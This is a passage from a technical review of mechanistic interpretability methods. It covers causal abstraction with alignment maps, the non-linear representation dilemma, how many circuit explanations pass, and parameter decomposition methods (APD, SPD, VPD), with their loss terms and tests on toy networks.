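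In trained networks, an algorithm's variables rarely correspond to separate sets of units. Geiger and others had earlier trained a network on the task and found no sets of units that could stand for P and Q. They did find a match after rotating a layer's activations, which means describing the same activations with a different set of perpendicular axes. Alignment maps for trained networks therefore usually begin with an invertible function that re-codes the activations. An intervention re-codes the activations, overwrites some of the new coordinates, and converts the result back. A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation by training it until the interventions produce the results the algorithm predicts.

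### Any algorithm fits if the map can be anything

The definition does not require the re-coding to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the re-coding can be any invertible function, under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally use, which only insert values that some input, or some earlier intervention of this type, would produce.

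The assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input. For each possible output, every layer must have some setting of its activations that leads to it. The network must be big enough to give each step of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with a spare unit in every layer. The network must also do the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely produce different activations for different inputs at every layer. They concede that the condition about outputs can fail in theory, though language models seem to meet it in practice.

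The equality task shows how the proof works. In any network that solves it, each of the 16 possible inputs produces its own pattern of activations. If we number the inputs, a map can re-code the pattern for input n as the pair (P, n), where P is the value the algorithm would compute. Suppose (1, 1, 1, 0) is input number 7. Its code is (1, 7). An intervention that sets P to 0 changes the code to (0, 7), which no input produces, so we are free to choose which activations the map assigns to it. The algorithm's answer here is "alike", so we choose an unused pattern from which the remaining layers output "alike". Doing this for every such pair makes the network's output match the algorithm's under every intervention. For algorithms with more steps, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer, and the spare units keep a record of earlier interventions.

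The resulting map is a table of the algorithm's answers. The only requirements on the network are that each layer still distinguishes the inputs and can still lead to every output. The map resembles the lookup table of invented weights that Bushnaq and colleagues used to argue against output match. Knowing the weights doesn't prevent this construction either, since building the map requires knowing what the later layers do with each pattern.

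The theorem that such maps exist might not matter much if nobody could find them, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them. They used a three-layer network that solves the equality task with more than 99 percent accuracy. When the maps were rotations, the match to the algorithm that computes P and Q was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which a researcher might take as evidence of where the network computes them. When the map was a reversible neural network, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so this evidence was gone. The most complex maps reached a match of more than 80 percent even on networks with random weights. But the match to an algorithm that starts by copying the first object stayed at around 50 percent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for that algorithm.

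They also studied Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on a language task, indirect object identification. Given "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Ann". The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names occur, then uses it to pick a name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Nonlinear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and alignment reached 100 percent with randomly initialised models. Those models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The most likely explanation is that the map itself had learned to do the task.

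### Which maps to allow

Restricting the maps to rotations avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly. A rotation will miss anything encoded another way, and a more flexible map may find structure that the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's activations, and never settled it.

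Results from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model give some informal support for simple maps. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A complex map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, whereas the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear encoding but that they can't justify the inference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

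Another argument for linear maps is that every layer starts by multiplying the incoming activations by a weight matrix, so the next layer can read a linear direction in one step. Geiger and colleagues find this plausible as a rule of thumb, and they know of no case in which a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks have done so, however. Even if the rule holds, it leaves infinitely many rotations to choose from.

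Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any program. David Chalmers answered that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Sutter's theorem brings the problem back even with this requirement. In their main reply to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map aligns with it, since the map would in principle let us control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains what the network does.

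They illustrate the difference with a second circuit for the equality task. One part, D, computes whether the first pair matches, but no other part uses D. Another part, E, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies E. Most people would say that this circuit doesn't work by comparing P with Q. Yet we can re-code it so that it does, by letting P be D and Q be 1 whenever D equals E. This requires a strange intervention, because to set P to 1 we have to set D to 1 and also rewire E so that it compares only the last two objects.

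The wiring does help here, because it shows that D connects to nothing downstream. Anyone who is allowed to overwrite parts but not rewire them will find that changing D has no effect, and will reject the account. A network's weights contain the same sort of information. We can't use them to determine which algorithm is right when the map is unrestricted, but they do show which interventions leave the rest of the network unchanged.

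Geiger and colleagues prefer to test whether the account generalises. If a child really solves the task by comparing P with Q, the child should cope when arrows replace the faces in the pictures. We can't make such predictions from an algorithm encoded in a way that is foreign to how the system works. One of Sutter's own experiments supports this. Maps trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with entirely new names. But the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so the result of the test depends on how different the new inputs are.

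An easier safeguard is to run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing every finding with the same method's result on a copy with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which standard statistics detected apparent responses to photographs of people. By this standard, a nonlinear map's perfect score on a trained Pythia model is no evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the map also scores perfectly on the random model. The comparison can reveal that a method finds mechanisms where there are none, but it can't settle which of two accounts is right when both beat the random copy.

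In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) later studied which re-codings preserve the meaning of an account. They start with activations already divided into blocks that each encode one concept. They prove that the largest class of re-codings that preserves every causal account built on those blocks consists of invertible changes inside each block, followed by a rearrangement of the coordinates. Their counterexample has two binary variables, x₁ and x₂. The re-coding keeps x₂ but replaces x₁ with a number that is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise. No information is lost, and every intervention still has an exact counterpart. But "set x₁ to 0" becomes "copy the second number into the first", and recovering x₁ requires both numbers. The re-coding of the circuit with the idle part D mixes two parts in much the same way.

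This gives a reason for rejecting maps that mix blocks, provided we know the blocks. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) suggests that the network itself may sometimes determine them. It considers two networks that solve the same task. If the task is hard enough and their activations match up to a linear transformation and a shift at two adjacent layers, their individual coordinates also match, apart from scaling. In such cases the units are not an arbitrary choice of axes. How often large trained networks meet these conditions is a separate question.

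### Counting the explanations that pass

Even with restricted maps, more than one account may meet the same criterion. A criterion is identifiable if it singles out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether criteria are identifiable, using networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. The first example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

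They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed its circuits, ran each one with everything else removed, and kept those with perfect accuracy. They looked for ways to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations. Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that matched the gates with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

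The network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The search from algorithms found another 159 perfect alignments, including some for each of the two algorithms. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

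Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of valid circuits, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. The problem of multiple valid circuits persisted with realistic data. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The procedure can count two circuits as different even if they differ only by one harmless connection. Many of the interpretations also come from forcing neurons to be logic gates. For instance, a neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. If we set the threshold between 0 and 1, it is an OR gate, and if we set it between 1 and 2, it is an AND gate. Either label works if we can label the rest of the circuit to match. The weights show that the neuron adds its inputs and that both labels are incomplete,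 but they don't determine which gate is correct.

But the main finding stands. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight, and all of the explanations they counted were explanations of the same weights.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues see two ways to respond. One is to accept several explanations as long as each lets us predict and control the network. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics are built on different basic quantities but give the same predictions. The other is to set stricter criteria for an explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one candidate in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. They look instead to a fuller version of causal abstraction, under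 which an explanation would have to cover every state of the network and include a causal reason for each part it leaves out.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two cases. Sometimes the data are too thin to decide between explanations, and then it helps to restrict which explanations are allowed. In other cases the network contains several pathways, each sufficient on its own. For example, an output might be on if either A or B is on, where both copy the same input. The circuit with only A reproduces the output, as does the circuit with only B, and neither can be made smaller. The first account predicts that the output will vanish without A, and the second that it will vanish without B. Switching off A and B one at a time shows that both predictions are wrong. Only the account that includes both pathways fits the results, so the existence of two sufficient circuits doesn't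 show that there are two equally good explanations.

Pretrained language models also contain alternatives of this kind. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three small language models on questions that take two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from a question about the first step alone. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer ("France") in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer.

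A simpler interpretation than two rival circuits for "France" is that each neuron pushes the model a little towards one answer, and the answer changes once the total push exceeds the model's initial preference. The effects of the neurons did roughly add up. Separate subsets that each sufficed were also much more common when the model's initial preference was weak (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. If this interpretation is right, a single list of how hard each neuron pushes covers all the subsets, but the question "which neurons are the circuit?" has no unique answer.

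*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can each reproduce a network's behaviour on the same task. A large network has so many combinations of connections that different ones add up to nearly the same result, and a small difference doesn't change the prediction if the highest-scoring answer is far enough ahead of the others.

Researchers disagree about whether the circuits found in practice are interchangeable in this way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the statistics of the inputs while keeping the task the same produced circuits that looked different but did the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that an analyst has to make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The two results are compatible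 because the first study varied the inputs and the second varied the analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) also found that changing several search settings at once gave many different circuits for one task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. A researcher can treat circuits that differ only in structure as samples of one mechanism, but if the circuits also behave differently, at least some of them describe the network incorrectly.

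### Comparing all the implementations

If many circuits can share an interpretation and a circuit can have many interpretations, comparing them one by one makes little sense, so Sun and Toneva compare whole sets. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets researchers ask whether two models work the same way without first working out how either one works.

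Nobody can list all the implementations, so their algorithm samples them. It starts with a circuit for each model, changes parts outside the circuit, and treats the result as another implementation of the same interpretation. It then checks whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Similarity is measured by how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other. The score is 1 if the variant and the other model are each closer about half the time, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

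Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting network and a counting network scored 0.01. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 models scored 0.13 against Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had found that the families use different circuits.

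So the method can detect differences between algorithms that outputs don't reveal, but it can't certify that an interpretation is correct, and it shares two of the difficulties above. It requires a circuit to determine which parts can be safely changed, and a mistake there would produce variants that don't share the interpretation. The definition also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. Sun and Toneva point out that if all maps are allowed, every circuit for the task implements an interpretation that merely restates the network's outputs. At the other extreme, if the interpretation is the full circuit and only one map is allowed, the only implementation is the network itself, and an equivalent model would need identical weights.

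In this framework, a network's weights are one point, and an interpretation corresponds to a region of possible weights. Knowing the point doesn't tell us which region to draw around it. The same weights can lie in the regions of two different interpretations, and Sun and Toneva describe the finding of Méloux and colleagues in these terms.

### Matching every step

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that a network contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour. They call this the ur-explanation and define it in terms of the structures the network has learned. Their layer-by-layer criterion, explanatory faithfulness, measures how closely an explanation matches the ur-explanation.

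This criterion is stricter than interchange-intervention accuracy at a few chosen places, and it would rule out an account that gives correct outputs through invented steps. But the result depends on what counts as a match. In the circuit with the idle part D, the values of P and Q can be calculated from D and E on every input, so even that account matches under a loose definition. If every number has to be the same, only the network's own arithmetic matches, and that explanation, though unique, helps a reader no more than a printout of the weights. Useful explanations fall between these extremes, where we must again decide which translations to allow.

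The weights determine which numbers depend on which, and sometimes they also indicate how to group those numbers. In the equality network, every unit in the second layer gives h₁ and h₂ the same weight, so the later layers depend on them only through their sum. That is a good reason to treat them as one part, and it comes from the weights alone. In a trained network, two units will hardly ever have exactly the same outgoing weights. Someone then has to decide how similar the weights must be to group the units, and whether a difference that could affect the later layers ever does.

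## Conditions for splitting weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition uses an optimiser to split a network's weights into parts. Researchers turn each condition that the parts should meet into a penalty, and the optimiser adjusts the parts until the total penalty is low. Three versions of the method appeared between January 2025 and May 2026. They differ mainly in the conditions a part must meet to count as a mechanism.

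### Faithful, minimal and simple

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers. A parameter component is another list of the same length. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may lie in many neurons and several layers, but together they form one component. Changing this component changes the output when the network uses the fact, but removing it should make no difference on any other input.

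Braun and colleagues split a network's weights into components, and consider it justified to call these the network's mechanisms if they meet three conditions. The components must sum to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality), and each should involve as little computational machinery as possible (simplicity).

Each condition excludes a trivial solution that the others allow. Sharkey explained to Filan in the interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that the whole network, as a single component, is faithful and minimal, so only simplicity excludes it. Single weights are simple and sum to the network, but minimality excludes them because a typical input needs a great many of them. Without faithfulness, the components could be any weights that happen to produce the right behaviour.

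The method uses rank to measure how much machinery a component contains. A rank-one matrix uvᵀ turns an input x into (v·x)u, so it reads one direction, v, and writes one, u. A rank-two matrix does this with two pairs of directions, and so on. The method penalises an approximation to the total rank of the components in use. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly each component influences the output, treats the k most influential as in use, and trains their sum to reproduce the network's output.

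*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes practical problems with an earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component takes up as much memory as the entire network. The user has to choose k, the average number of components active on each input, in advance, and even in toy networks the method found the known mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. The method also uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, and gradients are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed entirely.

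### Why parts must be removable in any combination

The three conditions also allow decompositions that misdescribe the network. For example, a network might have a single weight, 2, which doubles its input, and be trained on the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The sensible decomposition has one part. But we could give each training input its own part with weight 2, and add a remainder of 2 − 6 = −4 so that the four parts sum to 2. On input 1, the first part alone outputs 2, and on input 3, the third part alone outputs 6. This decomposition is faithful, needs only one part per input, and has extremely simple parts, but it describes the network as memorising three answers when it actually applies one rule.

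This is a small version of the lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues use to show that parameter faithfulness and matching outputs are not enough. Like theirs, it has no entry for a new input.

To exclude such tables, Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter definition of an unimportant part. The output must stay the same whether the part is present, absent or partly present, in any combination with the other unimportant parts. In the doubling network on input 1, the total weight is then

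2 + 2m₂ + 2m₃ − 4m_R,

where m₂ and m₃ multiply the parts for inputs 2 and 3, and m_R multiplies the remainder. Each of these multipliers, called masks, can take any value from 0 to 1. The output can therefore be anything from −2 to 6, when it should always be 2. The lookup table could pass only by counting every part as important on every input, which is exactly what the minimality condition penalises. A single part with weight 2 and no remainder passes easily.

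Removing all the unimportant parts at once is not a sufficient test. Suppose part A adds 5 to the score of some word, part B subtracts 5, and the rest of the network contributes 2, so the score is 2. Removing A and B together leaves it at 2, so a method that tries only this would discard both. But removing B alone gives 7, removing A alone gives −3, and halving A gives −0.5. If only A is called important, the score still moves between 2 and 7 as B's mask varies. Both parts therefore count as important, which is right because both affect the score in the unmodified network. The rule also discourages decompositions that contain an invented matrix and its negative, which an optimiser could otherwise add without changing the sum.

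Bushnaq and colleagues therefore adopt a working definition of mechanistic faithfulness in which every subset of components that includes the important ones must be enough to compute the output, on any input. The lookup table is parameter-faithful but fails this test. The definition still concerns only outputs, but it covers a whole region of altered weights, while ordinary output matching covers a single setting of the weights.

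### Random masks

Stochastic parameter decomposition, the June 2025 version, was the first to train for removal in any combination. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … 

Storing two short lists per subcomponent takes far less memory than storing a copy of the network, and no separate penalty for rank is needed. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For example, the toy network with three arrows has a two-row matrix that splits naturally into three subcomponents, one per arrow. A mechanism that spans several matrices or has a higher rank has to be reassembled afterwards by grouping subcomponents that the network uses together.

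The method also replaces k and the gradient estimates with a learned quantity, causal importance. For each subcomponent on each input, a small helper network predicts a number g between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. If g is 0, any amount of it can go. The mask is

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, so m always lies between g and 1. With g = 0.4, for instance, the training procedure may keep anything from 40 to 100 percent of the subcomponent.

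Bushnaq and colleagues trained these decompositions with four penalties. The first is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The second is the output error when every matrix is masked, and the third is the output error when one matrix is masked at a time. The fourth pushes g towards zero, because g = 1 everywhere would make the output errors trivially small.

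Nobody can test infinitely many combinations, but random masks give each region of them some chance of being tested. They also prevent the helper from encoding part of the answer in its choice of parts, which it could do if it alone controlled which parts were on. An unimportant part may be on anyway, so the output can't depend on its being off.

Random masks mostly test typical combinations, which can do much less damage than the worst one. In the example of A and B, if both importances were 0, random masks would typically shift the score by about 2, while the worst choice would shift it by 5. With thousands of parts, random sampling will almost never find the worst combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues moved from toy networks to language models, they found that a deliberate search could find masks that did more damage than random ones. In a post announcing their next method, they say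 this casts doubt on most other techniques for finding subnetworks, because those techniques remove parts at random, swap in values from other inputs, or remove as much as they can at once.

### The adversarial version in full

That next method is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave over. This remainder makes the sum exact by definition. But its causal importance is always 0, so its mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and the output must not depend on it. The lookup table's trick of hiding the difference in a part that is never in use therefore fails.

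The requirement that the parts sum to the network's weights is open to dispute. In an online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a reader objected that in superposition the same weights serve several computations, so the parts should sum to more than the whole. One of the paper's authors replied that in the existing theory of circuits in superposition, the weights of the individual circuits do sum to the network's weights, and that he had not managed to find a general framework in which they don't. The condition is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but it rests on the lack of a known alternative.

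The helper is now a single transformer that reads the network's activations at all the decomposed matrices and predicts g for every subcomponent at every position in the text. For the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the helper's dimensions imply that it has more than 500 million weights, compared with 28 million in the decomposed matrices. Because the helper is so much larger, it is even more important that it can't carry out the computation itself.

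Training minimises a weighted sum of five penalties:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder.

L_adversarial and L_stochastic measure how far the masked network's predictions move from the original ones. The stochastic term uses random values of r and applies the masks to a random selection of the matrices. The adversarial term uses a second optimiser to search for the values of r that change the predictions most. This promotes mechanistic faithfulness in the worst case. The stochastic term keeps training from stalling early on and from improving the worst case at the expense of the average.

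L_importance is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions, where g is a subcomponent's importance. It is meant to make each prediction use as few subcomponents as possible. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, an importance of 0.5 adds a quarter as much to the loss as an importance of 1. At p = 0.4, it adds about three quarters as much, so by the end of training the penalty is close to the number of subcomponents in use.

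L_frequency fixes a flaw in the earlier idea that rank one is simple enough. Two unrelated pieces that write to the same direction add up to another rank-one matrix, since uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such mergers, in which one subcomponent seemed to do two unrelated jobs. Separating the pieces doesn't lower L_importance. A merged piece that matters at four positions in a batch of text adds 4 to the penalty, and two separate pieces that matter at two positions each also add 4 in total. L_frequency multiplies each gᵖ by log₂(1 + n), where n is the subcomponent's total of gᵖ over the batch. Separating the pieces then lowers the penalty from 4 × log₂5 ≈ 9.3 to 4 × log₂3 ≈ 6.3.

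L_remainder is the average of the squared entries in Δ. In theory, the masks already make Δ irrelevant, but in practice the output errors never reach zero, and Δ can have a high rank and so hide complicated mechanisms. Penalising its size pushes the subcomponents to account for the weights.

Goodfire's own short account, *Paper Summary*, concludes that if subcomponents meet these conditions, we can be confident of having found real computational structure. The technical paper more cautiously calls them strong candidates for the network's mechanisms. The cautious version is easier to defend, because the argument rules out certain bad decompositions without showing that only the right one meets the conditions.

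### Combining explanations of single inputs

Each prediction uses only a few of the subcomponents, so VPD first yields explanations of single inputs. Understanding the network requires combining many of these explanations, which the strict rule on removal makes possible. Suppose the explanation of input x₁ uses the set of subcomponents S₁, and the explanation of x₂ uses S₂. Any subcomponent that is only in S₂ is unimportant on x₁, so adding it must leave the output for x₁ unchanged. The same holds for x₂ and the subcomponents that are only in S₁. A network built from both sets therefore gives approximately the right output on both inputs.

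A looser rule would not guarantee this. Suppose it drops A and B from the explanation of x₁ because their effects cancel there, while the explanation of x₂ needs A but not B. Each explanation works on its own, but when we combine them, A is present without B, and the score for x₁ rises from 2 to 7.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that one could, in principle, explain how the model handles single inputs, merge those explanations into an account of how it closes brackets or chooses pronouns, and continue until the account covers the whole model. They do not know whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this, or how robust it would have to be.

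### How much robustness to demand

Requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network in superposition can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and the idle circuits add a little noise to each computation. Suppose 100 idle circuits each shift a score by 0.1, half up and half down, so the shifts cancel. Random masks typically change the score by about 0.3, but an adversary who removes only the 50 circuits that push it down raises it by 5, as much as removing B did. If we counted this effect, most of the idle circuits would qualify as important, and we would lose a short explanation that most people would accept.

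The adversary has tuned this mask to one input. On another input, the noise from each circuit may have a different sign, so removing the same 50 circuits typically changes the score by only about 0.7. But removing B does the same damage wherever A and B cancel. To catch systematic faults and ignore the noise, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition with one set of adversarial values of r for a whole batch of inputs. During training, they carry the values over from batch to batch and adjust them only slightly each time. Because the values are chosen to do damage across a whole batch, this method can also miss a real fault that affects only a few rare inputs.

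The researchers admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how long the adversary should search. In their language model, a long enough search still finds masks that ruin the output. They suggest deciding by how people will use the decomposition. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology will remove parts that matter in biology texts, and that choice is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated input. They argue that if the decomposition withstands the removals people actually want to make, its failures elsewhere may not matter. They also concede that the idle circuits are slightly involved in the computation, so an account that omits them is only mostly faithful.

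This is a sensible standard for editing, where the editor chooses which parts to remove and can check the result. It is less helpful for ruling out a rare behaviour, because we don't know in advance which inputs and combinations matter.

### Duplicates and arbitrary splits

Even perfect robustness would leave out some mechanisms, because a network can contain two pathways that are each sufficient to produce the same output. For example, two parts might each add 5 to a signal that a later step caps at 5. Calling the first important and the second unimportant passes the test, and this account scores better on minimality than one that names both. The test therefore misses parts that duplicate each other, although it does catch parts that cancel each other out.

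Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) raise this problem in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* and say that no current version of parameter decomposition has solved it. Their variant, which decomposes only the weights a model uses on chosen inputs, missed many duplicate parts in a network they had trained to do the same task twice. A missed duplicate would be a serious problem for anyone trying to delete a fact, because the model could still retrieve the fact from the missed copy.

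The conditions also don't determine how to divide a mechanism whose rank is above one. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) passes on two numbers unchanged. One subcomponent could pass on the first number and another the second. Alternatively, one could pass on the average of the two numbers and the other each number's deviation from it. If the network always needs the whole matrix, both splits use two subcomponents every time, and no penalty favours either. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore regard the individual subcomponents in such a case as meaningless and only their sum as informative.

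Grouping the pieces after training helps with interpretation but cannot affect the training itself. Bushnaq and colleagues note that varying two pieces independently is a stricter test than varying them as one component. If A and B from the earlier example belonged to one component with a single mask m, the score would be 2 + 5m − 5m = 2 for every m, and the component would count as unimportant. Whether a cancelling pair counts as important therefore depends on where the boundaries between components lie, which is part of what the method is supposed to discover.

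A decomposition can make a subtler error in attention layers. The layer compares the signals that its query and key matrices write, so the decomposition can rotate both signals in the same way without affecting the comparison. Adversarial masks should prevent this, since they can pair an altered query matrix with the original key matrix. But Vigouroux and Sharkey find that the write directions in these matrices vary more between training runs than the others do, which they take as a sign that some drift remains.

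### Short descriptions of what?

Minimality and simplicity rest on the principle that the best explanation is the shortest. VPD looks for a short description of the weights that the network needs on each input. The VPD paper acknowledges that this is only a proxy for the ultimate goal, a short description of the computation.

A part's rank can easily be a poor guide to how simple its computation is. Passing on two numbers unchanged is about as simple as a computation can be, but it has rank two. A rank-one matrix can feed thousands of neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinearity, and the result may be very hard to describe. Sharkey told Filan that he and his colleagues were not fully happy with rank as a measure of simplicity. The frequency penalty corrects one failure of that measure. Its theoretical rationale is that a frequently used part has to be specified more precisely, but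 Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at its form largely by trial and error. They know of no general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

### The network's structure or the objective's?

A broader objection is that optimising for sparse, simple parts may produce them whether or not the network is organised that way. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights partly for this reason. If researchers leave the trained weights as they are, they argue, nobody has to ask whether the parts come from the model or from the objective that produced them. Heimersheim was also a lead author on the first decomposition paper.

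In the 2025 version of the method, strengthening the penalty on importance made subcomponents split into several pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this to a mathematical error that allowed importances to fall below zero. Correcting the error removes most of the splitting, which had looked like a property of the networks. VPD's settings also affect what it finds. If the frequency penalty is too weak, it tends to find fewer subcomponents, each with several meanings, and if the importance penalty is too strong, the decomposition reproduces the output badly.

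The strongest assumption is that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this and argue that a network without this property could not be divided into functional parts at all. In the comments on their post, a reader worried that the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind deception, might be active on a large share of the text. A co-author replied that VPD can find parts that are active almost everywhere, and had found one that attends to the previous word. He conceded that several circuits in one layer would be hard for VPD to separate if they were all active at every position. So if VPD returns one undivided part that is always active, this may reflect the limits of the method rather than the network's organisation.

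Another reply is to drop the assumption that there is one true decomposition. Sharkey told Filan that he was undecided about this, and that perhaps we should prefer the shortest and simplest explanation. On that view, the objective's influence on the result is not a problem, because the objective states what we want from an explanation. But then meeting the conditions shows only that the parts describe the network concisely, not that the network is built from them.

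Because a matrix has many possible decompositions, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, added a constraint from outside the weights by tying each part to a feature in the model's activations. They compared their method with VPD on one matrix from each of three pretrained models. A language model saw four passages on which a part was active and one passage from a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. With VPD's parts, the language model succeeded 20 percent of the time for Gemma-2-2B and 22 percent for Qwen-3-8B, compared with 62 and 57 percent with the new method's parts. In Qwen, removing the VPD parts that seemed to matter most to a feature was no more selective than removing random parts.

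VPD did poorly in this comparison, but Bushnaq and colleagues say that several of its settings need careful tuning for each new model, and they decomposed all the layers of their own model together. The rival method doesn't require its parts to sum to the weights or to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues left out both requirements because adding them had mixed or negative effects on the scores. The rival method's parts are easier to read and allow more selective edits, but they have not passed the test that excludes lookup tables. Nobody knows the true mechanisms of Gemma or Qwen, so we can't tell from the comparison which decomposition is closer to them.

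## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers don't know the mechanism of models like Gemma, so they also test their methods on small networks that they already understand. They run the method without using that knowledge, then compare the parts it returns with the parts they expected.

Researchers can make a network with a known mechanism by writing its weights, either by hand or with a compiler such as Tracr, which researchers at DeepMind released for transformers in 2023. The mechanism is then certain, but compiled weights are tidier than trained ones. For instance, Tracr normally gives every variable its own dimensions, so there is no superposition. Researchers can also train a network on a task so simple that its solution seems obvious. This produces more realistic weights, but somebody has to work out what the network learned, and may get it wrong. Most tests of parameter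 decomposition use trained networks.

### Five arrows in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues started with the network that returns its own input, this time with five inputs and two hidden units. Training often arranges the five arrows as a regular pentagon, and the expected answer is one component per arrow. Standard matrix factorisations such as the singular value decomposition can't find all five components, because they split a two-row matrix into at most two.

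The attribution-based method found components matching all five arrows. The average cosine between an arrow and its component was 0.998, where 1 means exactly the same direction, but the components were about 11 percent too short. In a larger version with 40 inputs and 10 hidden units, the cosine was 0.996 and the components were about 7 percent too short. Braun and colleagues suspect the penalty on rank causes this shortening, because in practice it also shrinks a component's weights. The method was also brittle on the five-input version, where it worked only after an adjustment that didn't help in other networks.

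The stochastic method, which has no such penalty, matched the directions in both versions to three decimal places and the lengths to within about 1 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it 20 subcomponents for the five arrows, and it left the other 15 at almost zero. Different random starting points gave the same result.

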